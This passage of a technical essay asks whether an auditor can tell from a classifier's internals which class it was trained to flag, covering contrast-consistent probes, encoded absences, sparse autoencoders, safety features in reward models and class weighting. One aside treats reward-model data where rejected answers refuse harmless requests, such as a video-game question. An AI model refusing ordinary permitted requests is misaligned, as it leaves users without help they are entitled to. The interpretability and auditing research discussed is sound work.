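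They turned this into a problem that has an exact solution and needs no random start. One version finds the axis v that minimises the sum of (v·x⁺)(v·x⁻) over all pairs, where x⁺ and x⁻ are the centred hidden features of the two texts in a pair. Suppose one pair has features (2, 1) and (−2, 1) and another has (−2, −1) and (2, −1). Along the first feature, the product is −4 in both pairs, so the sum is −8. Along the second, the product is 1 in both pairs, so the sum is 2. The method therefore chooses the first feature, which changes within each pair, over the second, which the two texts share.

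If we use v = (−1, 0) instead of (1, 0), both factors of every product change sign and the products stay at −4. The sign ambiguity is therefore exact, whereas in CCS it was nearly exact. The new method was about as accurate as CCS on the datasets where CCS was reliable. On the other datasets, its accuracy generally fell between that of the best and worst CCS runs.

The calculation also ranks the other axes, which shows whether the pairs isolate one property. Two axes stood out on the COPA dataset, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event. The stronger one predicted the correct answer about half the time. Schouten and Bloem looked at the answers with extreme values on this axis and found bad events at one end and good ones at the other: "His guests went hungry" scored 3.2 and "His guests were gracious" scored −2.3. The second axis predicted the correct answer with 70%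 accuracy. An auditor who paired insults with compliments could also find an axis for cheerfulness by mistake.

For statements about which country a city is in, the method found separate axes for whether the statement was true, whether it would be true without its "not", and whether it contained a "not" at all. A probe built from pairs like "You are pathetic" and "You are not pathetic" could pick up any of these three axes.

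One property can also have many usable axes. In the rerun mentioned above, the researcher trained 20 probes in a row, each at a right angle to all the earlier ones, and their accuracy fell only slightly. Removing the axis between the average true statement and the average false statement did lower accuracy to about 50%, but finding that axis requires labels.

### Recovering the sign

The easiest way to determine a probe's sign is to label a few statements. The odds calculation is the same as for pairs of comments. If a probe is 71.2% accurate and 15 of 20 labelled statements fall at the end expected under one sign, the odds in favour of that sign are about 8,500 to 1.

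A follow-up project at EleutherAI, a research group, developed a method that also computes an axis whose sign is arbitrary, then uses labelled statements to pick the sign that more often ranks true ones above false ones. The team called its empirical work largely unsuccessful because none of its methods worked predictably better on new kinds of questions. That was a problem with the choice of axis, and labels can set the sign whether or not the axis is a good one.

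Burns and colleagues also suggest a way to find the sign by logic. If two statements fall at opposite ends of the axis, such as "Cats are mammals" and "Paris is in Spain", one is true and the other is false, even if we don't know which. Joining them with "and" makes a false statement, and joining them with "or" makes a true one, so the end where the "and" statement falls is the false end.

This works because exchanging true and false everywhere turns the rule for "and" into the rule for "or" but leaves the rule for "not" unchanged. CCS uses only negation, so it can't distinguish the two ends. The auditor's knowledge of what "and" means still comes from outside the network.

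Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023) applied the idea in *Surely You’re Lying, Mr. Model* and reported that conjunctive logic made CCS fully unsupervised. This fix depends on the probe working for compound sentences as well as simple ones. Across about 500 evaluations, *CCS on compound sentences* found that probes trained on simple sentences were unlikely to work on compound ones in Llama 2 70B, though there was some transfer in Llama 3 70B.

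More sentences can make up for poor transfer, as long as the probe is right more often than not. At 55% accuracy on compound sentences, 100 independent sentences would typically give odds of only 7 to 1 in favor of the correct sign, but 400 would give about 3,000 to 1. But if the probe is systematically wrong about "and", more sentences will make the auditor more confident in the wrong sign.

### Joining harassing and acceptable passages

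Harassment has a similar asymmetry. A text that joins two comments is harassing if either comment is (the rule for "or"), but acceptable only if both are (the rule for "and"). An auditor who doesn't know which end of an axis represents harassment could therefore paste together one comment from each end and see which end the result is closer to.

Suppose the probe scores "You are pathetic, stop writing here" at 2.0, "You are brilliant, keep writing here" at −1.5, and the two joined into one comment at 1.4. The midpoint of the first two scores is 0.25, so the joined comment is on the insult's side, which means harassment is at the positive end. If the probe's signs were reversed, the scores would be −2.0, 1.5 and −1.4, and the same comparison would correctly place harassment at the negative end.

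I would expect this to be less dependable than the logical version. 

A reply that quotes an insult to condemn it contains a harassing passage but isn't harassment. Some networks also roughly average over a text, so the joined comment scores near the midpoint and the test is uninformative. Google's linear monitor had this problem with long prompts.

A bigger difficulty is that other properties follow the same rule. A text contains praise if any part of it does, for example. If the axis tracked praise instead of harassment, the joined comment would fall at the praise end, and the auditor would mistake that for the harassing end. She can use the test to find the sign only if she already has good reason to think that the axis separates harassment from acceptable text.

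Even from a perfect result, she would learn only which end of the axis represents harassment. The joined comment falls in the same place in Anna's network as in Ben's. Google's designers chose the maximum in their selected monitor to suit its task, but the asymmetry here comes from the meaning of harassment and would exist whichever class the developers wanted to flag.

### CCS on harmful and safe statements

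Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, applied CCS to a distinction much closer to harassment. They wrote pairs of harmful and safe statements, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". In other pairs, the two statements differed only by a "not". Their method, Polarity-Aware CCS, adds "Yes" and "No" to each statement and so gets four scores per pair:

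- a, for the safe statement with "Yes"
- b, for the safe statement with "No"
- c, for the harmful statement with "Yes"
- d, for the harmful statement with "No"

Accepting the safe statement should go with rejecting the harmful one, so a should be close to d, and b close to c. Two metrics measure this:

Polar Consistency = ½[(a − d)² + (b − c)²] × sign(a − c) × sign(d − b)

Contradiction Index = ac + bd

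The second sign in the published formula compares a score with itself, which must be a misprint, since the surrounding text defines the difference as d − b. A good probe has a Polar Consistency slightly above zero and a low Contradiction Index. A negative Polar Consistency means the probe favours the safe statement with one ending and the harmful statement with the other.

The first two rows of the table are examples from the paper. The third row reverses the probe in the first, and the fourth shows a probe that has learned nothing.

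| Pattern | a | b | c | d | Polar Consistency | Contradiction Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe-aligned" | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| "Harm-aligned" | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| First row with the probe reversed | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Uninformative | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The uninformative probe has an ideal Polar Consistency, so this metric means little without the other one or the accuracy.

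Sadiekh and colleagues ran the method on every layer of 16 language models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma and several small models fine-tuned on hate speech. They used three datasets. The first had 622 pairs of both kinds. The second had 625 pairs whose statements differed by a "not", which appeared about equally often in the harmful and safe statements. The third replaced each "not" in the second with the meaningless string "ttt".

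The probe separated harmful from safe statements with at least 75% accuracy in 28% of layers in models with at least 2 billion parameters, but in only 1.6% of layers in smaller models. Replacing "not" with "ttt" changed the larger models' Polar Consistency by 0.274 on average and their Contradiction Index by 0.322. These metrics differed by only 0.030 and 0.073 between the first two datasets, so they depend on the negation's meaning and not just on the sentence's form. The separation was still fairly weak. Even in layers with at least 75% accuracy, the larger models had a median Contradiction Index of 0.41, which is closer to the 0.5 of an uninformative probe than to zero.

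Models fine-tuned to follow instructions generally had higher accuracy and lower contradiction than their base versions, and fine-tuning on tasks such as hate speech detection had a similar effect in the small models. An auditor might take good figures as a hint that a network was trained on harmful text, but the metrics don't depend on which class that training flagged. Reversing a probe subtracts each score from 1, which never changes Polar Consistency and changes the Contradiction Index only if the four scores don't add up to 2.

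CCS alone can't support the paper's description of the "harm-aligned" pattern as belief in harmful statements over safe ones. The probe in the third row is a "safe-aligned" probe reversed, and its scores are almost the same as those of the "harm-aligned" example, so the same model with the same hidden features could produce either pattern. A few statements that the auditor has labelled true or false would show which end of the axis stands for truth.

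## Describing features that respond to presence or absence

An auditor can describe what each hidden feature responds to instead of combining the features into a probe. She might expect a harassment detector to contain features that respond to insults and threats, and a detector of acceptable text to contain features that respond when they are missing. If so, the descriptions would show whether the classifier was trained to detect harassment or acceptable text.

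Anna's and Ben's networks are a counterexample because they have identical units but opposite labels. The symmetry argument doesn't explain what those units look like, or how a network can detect acceptable text without any units for it. Research on image classifiers answers both questions, and research on text classifiers shows how easily a description can get the sign wrong.

### Attribution and feature visualisation

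Attribution methods divide an output among the parts of the input. Integrated gradients, a common one, compares the input x with a blank input x′ and averages the gradient of the score f over the points between them:

attribution of part i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ

The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). For a linear readout and a blank input of zeros, each hidden feature's attribution is its activation times its weight. In the first section, "You are pathetic, stop writing here" had activations of (2.0, 0.5, −1.0) and the readout had weights of (1.5, −1.0, −0.5), so the attributions are 3.0, −0.5 and 0.5. Reversing the readout changes them to −3.0, 0.5 and −0.5.

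These signs depend on the polarity of the output, but Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *What is Missing?* that many attribution methods report only sizes. Such a method would give 3.0, 0.5 and 0.5 for both readouts, so a picture that highlights the important words would look the same for Anna's network as for Ben's.

Attribution also gives credit only to what is in the input. A comment may score as acceptable because it contains no insult, but attribution cannot credit that absence to any word in the comment.

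Feature visualisation looks for inputs that activate a unit as strongly as possible. With images, a program can construct such an input by adjusting pixels. With text, researchers more often collect the passages that produce the highest activations and look for what they have in common. This works well for a unit that responds to insults, but for one that responds to their absence, the top passages might be a recipe, a football result and a thank-you note, none of which would contain the insults that explain the unit's behaviour.

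### How a unit encodes an absence

Hesse and colleagues give a precise definition of such a unit. A unit encodes the absence of a concept in a given input if adding the concept lowers its activation:

activation(input with the concept) < activation(input without it)

This is stricter than saying the unit is inactive when the concept is present. A unit that responds only to recipes is inactive for most insults, but adding an insult to a recipe may not change its activation.

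A network can build an encoded absence from a negative weight and a positive source. Suppose one unit has an activation a of 2 for insulting comments and 0 for polite ones. A unit in the next layer computes

z = max(0, 1.5 − a)

The maximum is the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. The new unit has an activation of 1.5 for polite comments and 0 for insulting ones. Without the bias of 1.5, it would be 0 for both and carry no information. The positive source can also be an average over the previous layer or the activation of another unit. If the source is a unit that responds to comments addressed to another reader, the new unit responds to comments that address another reader without insulting them, so it encodes the presence of one property and the absence of another.

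Rightward motion excites some neurons in fruit flies, and leftward motion inhibits them. Hesse and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand to imitate these neurons. The output had weights of 1 and −1 from units for the two directions of motion. Integrated gradients and the most activating image patch both showed only the motion that excited the output, so an auditor relying on them would have missed the motion that inhibited it.

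### The green-pixel network

They then trained a network to separate images with a green pixel from images without one. The training set had 20,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, each with 8 to 12 red, blue or purple pixels on a black background. Half of the images also had one green pixel. The network had two hidden channels (units applied at every position in the image), one output for each class, and no biases.

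One hidden channel came to respond to green and the other to red and blue. The "no green" output had a positive weight from the red and blue channel and a negative weight from the green channel, as in the construction above. The "green" output's weights from the same two channels had the opposite signs but differed in size.

This network therefore contains a detector of P ("this image has a green pixel") and a detector of not-P, which share all their hidden features. The absence of green first appears at the output, where the readout subtracts the green channel, and neither hidden channel encodes it. An auditor who looked only at the hidden channels would find a unit for green and might conclude that the network was a green detector, which is true only of the P output.

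The same thing can happen with harassment. If a hidden unit responds to insults with activation a, Anna's readout could be a − 1.5 and Ben's could be 1.5 − a. Ben's score then encodes the absence of insults, even though all his hidden units respond to their presence. Applying the definition of an encoded absence to the final score reveals the score's polarity, but applying it to the hidden units doesn't reveal which class Ben coded as 1.

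Training such a small network didn't always succeed, so Hesse and colleagues ran it five times and analysed the best result. The example shows that two opposite detectors can share features, but not how often this happens in larger networks.

### Finding encoded absences

When Hesse and colleagues applied attribution and visualisation to the "no green" output in the usual way, neither revealed the green pixel. Attribution highlighted the red and blue pixels of an image without green, and the visualisation also showed red and blue pixels. Two small changes made the green pixel visible.

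Researchers usually explain an output with images of its own class. Non-target attribution uses images from other classes instead. For the "no green" output, the researcher computes attributions on an image that contains a green pixel, and that pixel receives a negative attribution. An auditor of the harassment classifier could compute the attributions for "acceptable" on an insulting comment and see which words count against that label.

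Visualisation by minimisation looks for the inputs that lower a unit's value the most. The value has to be measured before the ReLU, because afterwards every suppressed unit is at zero and looks the same as one the input didn't affect. For the "no green" output, this method produced the green pixel.

Both changes can mislead an auditor. Attributions are noisy, so a negative one doesn't prove that adding the concept would lower the unit's activation. Hesse and colleagues checked several cases by inserting the concept. Some activation functions, such as tanh, allow large negative outputs, so a network could use a unit's negative values to represent the presence of something. An auditor who assumed that high values meant presence would interpret such a unit backwards.

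### Patches that suppress units

Hesse and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks encode absences, using three image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For each unit in the last layer before the readout, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a corner of each. The patches were either random or taken from the image regions that had given the unit its highest or lowest values. The table shows the average activation over all units.

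| Network | No patch | Random patch | Most activating patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

In VGG19, a random patch lowered the average by 0.30 and a least activating patch by 2.04. The effect in the third network, a transformer, was smaller. (Its figures use the lowest value over the pieces of each image, so they aren't comparable with the others.)

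Least activating patches had a statistically significant effect on all 512 units in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in ViT-B/16. The size of the drop in activation is better evidence than these counts, because any unit with some negative incoming weights probably has an input that lowers its activation, and the researchers had selected the patches for their low activations.

They also tested an older method, from Mu and Andreas, which describes units with logical formulas such as "water and not blue". Inserting the concept that follows the "not" into images had almost the same effect as inserting a random patch, with averages of 2.51 and 2.53 in VGG19. This method only checks that the unit's activity and the concept don't overlap in a set of images, so a "not" in a description is weak evidence that the concept suppresses the unit.

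Encoded absences also affected the final classification, though perhaps not by much. For each image that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, the researchers pasted in eight patches that suppressed its most important unit. The predicted class changed for 84% of images, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch showing a different animal also adds evidence for that animal. When the researchers prevented any unit's activation from rising, the predicted class changed for 8.2% of images, compared with 3.5% for random patches.

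### The same units for opposite objectives

Many units in ResNet-50 became more active for one class and less active for a similar one. For example, one unit that was important for recognising Border Collies had some of its lowest values for patches showing Leonbergers, another dog breed. We could correctly describe it either as a Border Collie unit or as a unit for the absence of Leonbergers.

A text classifier could have one unit, q, that rises with compliments and falls with insults, and another, a, that rises with insults. Anna's and Ben's readouts might both use these units, with Anna's computing a − q and Ben's computing q − a. An insulting comment with a = 2 and q = 0 would score 2 in Anna's network and −2 in Ben's. A polite comment with a = 0 and q = 1.5 would score −1.5 in Anna's and 1.5 in Ben's.

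The unit q encodes the absence of insults. It is equally useful for detecting acceptable text and harassment, since a high value is evidence for the first and against the second. Finding a thousand such units, rather than one, would give an auditor no better evidence of which the classifier was trained to detect.

Hesse and colleagues' experiment with skin images shows that a classifier can use an absence to detect P. In a dataset of skin lesions, some photographs of benign lesions contain coloured patches, and a classifier can learn to rely on them. The researchers strengthened this association by adding a coloured patch to every benign training image and to no malignant one, so the classifier could recognise a malignant lesion by the absence of a patch.

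A common remedy adds a penalty to the training loss for any attribution that falls inside the patch. The usual penalty covers only the output for the image's own class. Since only benign images had patches, it discouraged the network from using a patch as evidence for "benign" but left the "malignant" output free to use its absence. The researchers added a second penalty for the "malignant" output on the same images. These are the shares of malignant images that each version classified correctly, with the average accuracy for both classes when no image has a patch:

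| Training | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch added | Average of both classes, no patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Penalty on presence | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Penalty on presence and absence | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

A network trained on images without patches also averaged 0.81, and the researchers conclude that their strategy removes the bias. In the middle column, however, adding a patch to malignant images still reduced the share classified correctly from 0.88 to 0.43, which suggests that the strategy removed only part of the bias.

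The two penalties differ because the classifier has a separate output for each class. With a single score f, the score for the opposite class would be −f, and its attributions would be the same numbers with their signs reversed. The penalty ignores signs, so penalising one class would also penalise the other. In that design, "uses the presence of a patch to detect benign lesions" and "uses the absence of a patch to detect malignant ones" would describe the same computation.

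### If presence is easier to represent

One could still argue that it is possible to infer a classifier's objective from its units, because presence and absence are not equally easy to represent. Insults and threats have recognisable forms. Acceptable comments may have nothing in common except lacking those forms, so a network would probably develop more units for harassment.

There is a little evidence for this. Hesse and colleagues repeated the patch test at one point within each of ResNet-50's four main stages. In the second stage, a random patch gave an average activation of 0.45 and a least activating one 0.38. In the third, the averages were 0.24 and 0.18. The proportional difference was much larger in the first stage (0.07 and 0.02) and the last (0.16 and 0.03). They suggest that the middle layers mainly build features from things that are present. But they measured activations before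 the network adds in the output of earlier layers, so the test may understate how much information about absences the middle layers carry. Also, none of the 1,000 ImageNet categories is the absence of another, so the experiment didn't test an objective like Ben's.

Suppose the reply is right, and an auditor finds 40 units for insults and threats but only three for politeness. She has learned that harassment has more recognisable marks than acceptable text in this data. But the network needs those marks to separate the two classes whichever one its developers code as 1. By the label-flip symmetry, Anna's and Ben's networks are equally likely to show this pattern, so finding it doesn't change her odds on which one she has.

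People usually build classifiers to catch the class with recognisable marks, such as spam, tumours or harassment, so an observer could reasonably guess what a classifier was trained to detect without examining the network. Counting the network's units would be useful only if the observer didn't know which class had the marks.

### Sparse autoencoders and two-sided features

So far, the descriptions have been of individual units, but a unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. Its encoder turns the hidden features h into a longer list z, and its decoder rebuilds h from that list:

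z = ReLU(Eh + e)

ĥ = Dz + d

Training minimises the squared distance between h and ĥ plus a penalty on the size of z, which keeps most entries of z at zero. Some versions have no penalty and instead keep only the k largest entries. Each entry in z is a feature, and the matching column of D is the vector that the feature adds to ĥ.

Neither part of this loss uses the classifier's labels or its readout, so an autoencoder trained on Anna's hidden features would be the same as one trained on Ben's from the same initial weights. To learn whether a feature raises or lowers the score, the auditor has to combine the feature's vector with the readout, or change the feature and record how the score changes, as in the experiments that test the output.

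Most sparse autoencoders allow only zero or positive activations, which makes two-sided properties hard to represent. Suppose the hidden features have an axis on which compliments lie at −1.5 and insults at 2.0. *AbsTopK* (2025) argues that such an autoencoder must either split the axis into an insult feature and a compliment feature, or lose one side. It proposes keeping the k entries with the largest absolute values, so one feature can be 2.0 for an insult and −1.5 for a compliment. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also allows signed activations, and notes that splitting uses two features for every two-sided axis.

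An auditor who uses the standard design could thus report a "harassment feature" and an "acceptable text feature", while one who uses a signed autoencoder could report a single feature for both. The sign of that feature would be arbitrary, because an activation of 2.0 on a vector v adds the same amount to ĥ as an activation of −2.0 on −v. The autoencoder's random initialization therefore determines whether harassment or acceptable text gets the positive values.

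The choice of vectors can even change whether a feature seems to favour harassment. Take the hidden features (2, 1) and Anna's readout (0.8, −0.5), which give a score of 1.1. Here are two ways to write (2, 1) as a sum of two feature vectors:

| Feature vectors | Activations | Contributions to the score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 and 1 | 1.6 and −0.5 |
| (1, 1) and (1, 0) | 1 and 1 | 0.3 and 0.8 |

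Both reconstructions are perfect, and each adds up to 1.1. One feature counts against harassment with the vectors in the upper row, but both count in favour with those in the lower row.

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, studied overlaps like the one in the lower row. They trained four families of sparse autoencoders on Pythia-160M, a small language model, and measured the interaction between features i and j as

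(dᵢ · dⱼ) × average of zᵢzⱼ

where dᵢ and dⱼ are the features' vectors. The interaction is large when the vectors overlap and the features are often strongly active together. When the encoder had to reuse the decoder's vectors and had no biases, features that were often active together ended up nearly at right angles. When the encoder had its own weights, many such features pointed partly the same way. Their interactions, counting positive and negative ones together, then amounted to roughly 40% to 50% of the average squared length of the reconstruction.

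Costa and Tolooshams caution that these measurements don't show which design finds more meaningful features. They also cite work by others in which repeated training runs produced different lists of features. An auditor should therefore be suspicious of any conclusion that depends on one autoencoder.

### Text classifiers

Kerrigan and colleagues built a tool called SAEfarer for exploring the features of text classifiers. The autoencoder for their news-topic classifier had 6,144 features, of which eight could be active for any one token. The tool ranks features by how the classifier labels the articles that activate them. For example, a user can look for features related to sport by asking for those with the highest share of articles that the classifier labels "Sports". One feature found this way responds to match statistics. A user can also search for features associated with a specific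 mistake, such as labelling science articles as business.

This ranking measures association, so a feature can be common in articles labelled "Sports" without contributing to the label. The ranking also needs a baseline when one class is rare. If 7.6% of comments on the news site are harassment and a feature has no connection to harassment, about 92% of the comments that activate it will still be acceptable. An auditor who ranked features by that share could easily mistake the high percentage for evidence of an "acceptable text" feature.

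Kerrigan and colleagues asked five doctoral students to try the tool. The students generally liked the rankings, but some doubted the autoencoder's quality because they couldn't interpret certain features or reproduce their behaviour. The tool showed only short snippets, and a feature's activation can depend on text outside the snippet. Another study of sparse autoencoders, *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025), also looks for concepts that influence text classifiers.

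Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) measured signed effects directly in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*. They fine-tuned Google's language model Gemma-2-2b to recognise AI-generated text and trained autoencoders on four of its layers. Another language model wrote a description of each feature from 10 example documents, then used the description to predict how strongly the feature would respond to 50 documents. The researchers kept features whose predicted and actual rankings correlated above a threshold, such as 0.7, and trained a logistic regression on them.

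The table shows some of the strongest features of detectors for AI-written peer reviews of scientific papers. Each feature's effect was measured by setting the feature to zero and recording the change in the detector's score. A positive effect means the feature pushes the score towards "AI".

| Feature responds to | Effect | Human reviews with the feature | AI reviews with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
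| requests for more detail or clarification | +1.00 | 1,400 | 79,922 |
| double colons after bold headings | +0.67 | 11 | 54,293 |
| "I" at the start of a sentence | −0.92 | 78,205 | 10,209 |
| a closing bracket before a full stop | −0.75 | 45,779 | 30 |

The detectors use recognisable features of both human and AI writing, and none of the four descriptions mentions an absence. If the researchers had coded human text as 1, the detectors could have used the same features with the opposite signs. A reader given only the descriptions could not tell whether the developers wanted to catch machine-written reviews or certify human ones.

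The effects were checked by asking a language model to rewrite documents to remove one feature at a time. For the peer reviews, the score moved in the predicted direction for 89% to 99% of features, depending on the detector. For a broader collection of texts, the range was 60% to 81%, where guessing would give 50%. The predicted direction is therefore fairly reliable for the reviews but much less so for varied text.

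In this study, an auditor's account of what the classifier relied on would also have depended on her choice of autoencoder. Two of the detectors used the same network, the original Gemma-2-2b, which nobody had trained to recognise AI text. One had a general-purpose autoencoder, and the other had the same autoencoder after further training on texts from the detection task. On the broader collection, the strongest features from the general-purpose version responded mostly to topics and sources, such as HTML code and software licences. The strongest feature from the further-trained version responded to phrases like "As an AI language model".

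Both of these detectors also did better than the one built on the fine-tuned model on some unfamiliar texts. On one such test set, with all features included, their F1 scores were 88.9 and 92.2, compared with 76.1 for the fine-tuned model's detector. Dugan and colleagues suspect that the original model had already learned features of AI text from its general training, much as Qwen3-8B could separate safe from unsafe text without being trained as a filter.

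### Safety features in a reward model

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used a sparse autoencoder to look for safety features in reward models. They fine-tuned two small Llama models on about 102,000 pairs of chosen and rejected answers, then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on each model's activations. For each feature, they added up its activations over all the chosen answers (h⁺) and all the rejected ones (h⁻) and computed

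s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features and prevents rare features from getting extreme scores. If a feature has h⁺ = 300 and h⁻ = 100, and C is 100, its score is 0.4. They ranked the features by the size of s, ignoring the sign. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then rated the top features from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety. The researchers kept those rated 5, which left 32.

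If we swap "chosen" and "rejected" throughout the data, h⁺ and h⁻ change places and the example's score becomes −0.4. The ranking depends only on the size of each score, so it doesn't change. The 32 features would therefore be the same for a reward model trained to prefer unsafe answers, as long as its hidden features were the same. But NExT-Guard's monitor used only the features with the highest positive scores, so its list would change.

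The researchers treat positive features as safe behaviour and negative ones as unsafe behaviour. This fits many of their examples, such as a positive feature for refusing to give illegal guidance and a negative one for insulting language. But feature 1472, which has the largest score (s = +0.59), is positive, and GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful material. Feature 11702 is on the negative list, although its description is about avoiding harm.

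One example for feature 11702 suggests why its sign is negative. A user asks how to perform a backstab in the video game Dark Souls. The chosen answer explains how, and the rejected answer refuses, calling it unsafe. A feature that responds to cautious language could well be more active in rejected answers if many of them refuse harmless requests. The negative sign would then be correct, and the mistake would be to read "rejected" as "unsafe". Feature 1472 is harder to explain, but it may respond to any discussion of discrimination, including answers that condemn it.

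Shi and colleagues tested the causal effect of feature 3389, which GPT-4o associated with refusing harmful requests and discouraging violence. They multiplied its activation by five while the reward model scored 20 pairs about safety and 20 from general chat. The chosen answers' scores rose by an average of 1.04 in the safety pairs and 0.02 in the chat pairs. In one safety pair examined separately, the chosen answer's score rose from 4.72 to 5.94 and the rejected answer's didn't change. These results are better evidence of the feature's sign than s is, but they cover one feature and very few pairs.

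They also used the 32 features to select training pairs. Altering or removing a small share of those pairs changed the reward models' accuracy on safety questions while mostly preserving their accuracy on general chat. The features therefore pick out data that matter for safety, whether or not each feature's description has the right sign.

### Descriptions that assume a purpose

The rating instructions may have contributed to the confusion about signs. They described GPT-4o's task as evaluating the "safety characteristics" of features, and gave "unsafe content or refusal" as examples of what deserved a 5. A feature for insults and a feature for refusing to write insults would both get the top score. The rating measures how relevant a feature is to safety and, by design, doesn't distinguish features for unsafe content from features for refusal.

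The same instructions seem to have influenced the written explanations. For a feature that responds to personal data, GPT-4o wrote that the activations were "strongly related to safety concerns". The human-written description refers only to personal information, privacy and the relevant laws. For another feature, GPT-4o described unsafe content and instructions for cybercrime, while the human-written description lists topics related to cybersecurity, such as malware and information theft. The human-written description would fit both a defender's manual and an attacker's, but GPT-4o's makes the feature sound like a detector of attacks.

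Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with human ones for 500 random features. More than 80% were identical and none differed by more than two points. This agreement supports the relevance ratings, but the human raters had the same instructions, so any expectation the instructions created could have affected both sets of ratings. The comparison also didn't cover whether a feature stood for safe or unsafe behaviour.

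Dugan and colleagues note that automatic descriptions also tend to be too broad. If a feature responds to "Tom" only after "Hello", and every "Tom" in the sample follows "Hello", the description will probably be just "Tom". The check will give it a perfect score, because every "Tom" in the test documents follows "Hello" too. In an informal test, about half of the descriptions the researchers examined were too broad to some degree. On the news site, a feature that responds to "pathetic" in any context could get the description "personal insults" if the auditor's examples contained only insults. Testing the feature on a comment about the home team's pathetic second half would reveal the mistake.

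An auditor can reduce the influence of describers' expectations by hiding the classifier's purpose from whoever writes the descriptions. She could also give the same examples to two other describers, telling one that the classifier detects harassment and the other that it detects acceptable comments. If one writes "insults aimed at other readers" and the other "violations of polite conversation", the examples support only what the two descriptions have in common. She should then determine the sign of the feature's effect by measuring the change in the classifier's score.

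## Looking for traces of unequal training

When training treats both classes alike, the hidden features can't reveal the label coding. But developers often treat the classes differently. They may penalise errors on one class more heavily, leave a class out of the data, or start from a language model pretrained on text that contains the label words. These choices can leave traces in the trained network. An auditor who finds a trace still has to work out whether it indicates which class the developers wanted to detect.

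| Training choice | Mark on the hidden features | Mark on the readout | What the mark can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class weights | yes, though it may fade | yes, mostly in the bias | the class whose errors cost more |
| Focal loss without class weights | yes | yes | neither class |
| Non-zero starting bias | only through later updates | yes | the class the developers expected to be rare |
| Training on one class | yes | often no trained readout | the class in the data |
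| Pretrained label words | yes | only if fine-tuning changes it | the word that training attached to harassment |

### Weighting harassment tenfold

Suppose 20% of the comments in some group of similar comments are harassment. Ordinary training with enough data gives each of them a harassment probability of about 0.20, which makes the classifier calibrated for this group. If the developers multiply the loss on harassing comments by ten, the average loss for the group becomes

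−10 × 0.20 × log p − 0.80 × log(1 − p)

This is lowest at p = 2.0 / (2.0 + 0.8) = 0.71. The weight multiplies the odds by ten, from 0.25 to 2.5, which adds log 10, or about 2.3, to the score. An auditor with her own labelled comments could notice that only 20% of the comments given a probability of about 0.71 are harassment.

Suppose the developers code acceptable text as 1 and keep the tenfold weight on harassing comments. The output, which is now the probability of acceptable text, falls from 0.80 to 0.29, so the implied probability of harassment is again 0.71. The auditor can therefore tell that training gave harassing comments more weight, but she would see the same shift under either coding.

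She can conclude that harassment was also the target only with a further premise, such as that developers give more weight to the class they want to detect. Developers often do this, but Google gave more weight to false alarms when it set the threshold of its cyberattack monitor.

The readout could produce the whole shift by adding 2.3 to its bias, or subtracting 2.3 if acceptable text is coded 1. The hidden features change too, because the weight also multiplies the gradient they receive. In the example of Anna and Ben, the tenfold weight changes that gradient for the harassing comment from (−0.200, 0.125) to (−2.00, 1.25). Ben's mirrored network receives the same gradient, so the hidden features of both networks still match.

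### Imbalance in the data

Sampling can have nearly the same effect as a class weight. Suppose 7.6% of the site's comments are harassment, and the developers discard acceptable comments at random until the two classes are equally common. This multiplies the odds of harassment in the training data by 12. The classifier then gives a probability of 0.75 to comments that have a 20% chance of being harassment on the site. The auditor could hardly distinguish this from a tenfold weight using the scores alone.

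If the developers discard no comments, 7.6% of the training comments are harassment whether they label harassment 1 or 0. The network may well learn less about the rare class, and its average harassment probability will be low, but both effects are the same for Anna and Ben. These effects reveal only which class was rare, which the auditor could also learn by reading a few hundred comments from the site.

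### When the effect of class weights fades

The shift from 0.20 to 0.71 assumes that the network can't fit all its training labels, but large networks often can. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to separate 5,000 photographs of cats from 5,000 of dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear effect on that number. The same happened when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases.

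A small example shows why. All the harassing comments are at h = 1 and all the acceptable ones at h = −1, the score is wh + b, and harassing comments count ten times as much in the loss. For w = 5, the best bias is about 1.16, which puts the boundary between the classes at h = −0.23. Because the classes are perfectly separable, training can keep lowering the loss by increasing w. At w = 50, the best bias is still about 1.15, but the boundary is at h = −0.023, almost exactly halfway between the classes. The class weight still affects the bias but hardly affects any decision.

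Byrd and Lipton also compared the final networks' answers image by image. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random start. The comparison isn't quite fair, because each differently weighted model was a majority vote of nine networks, which is steadier than a single network's answer. Still, the weighting seems to have mattered little by the end of training.

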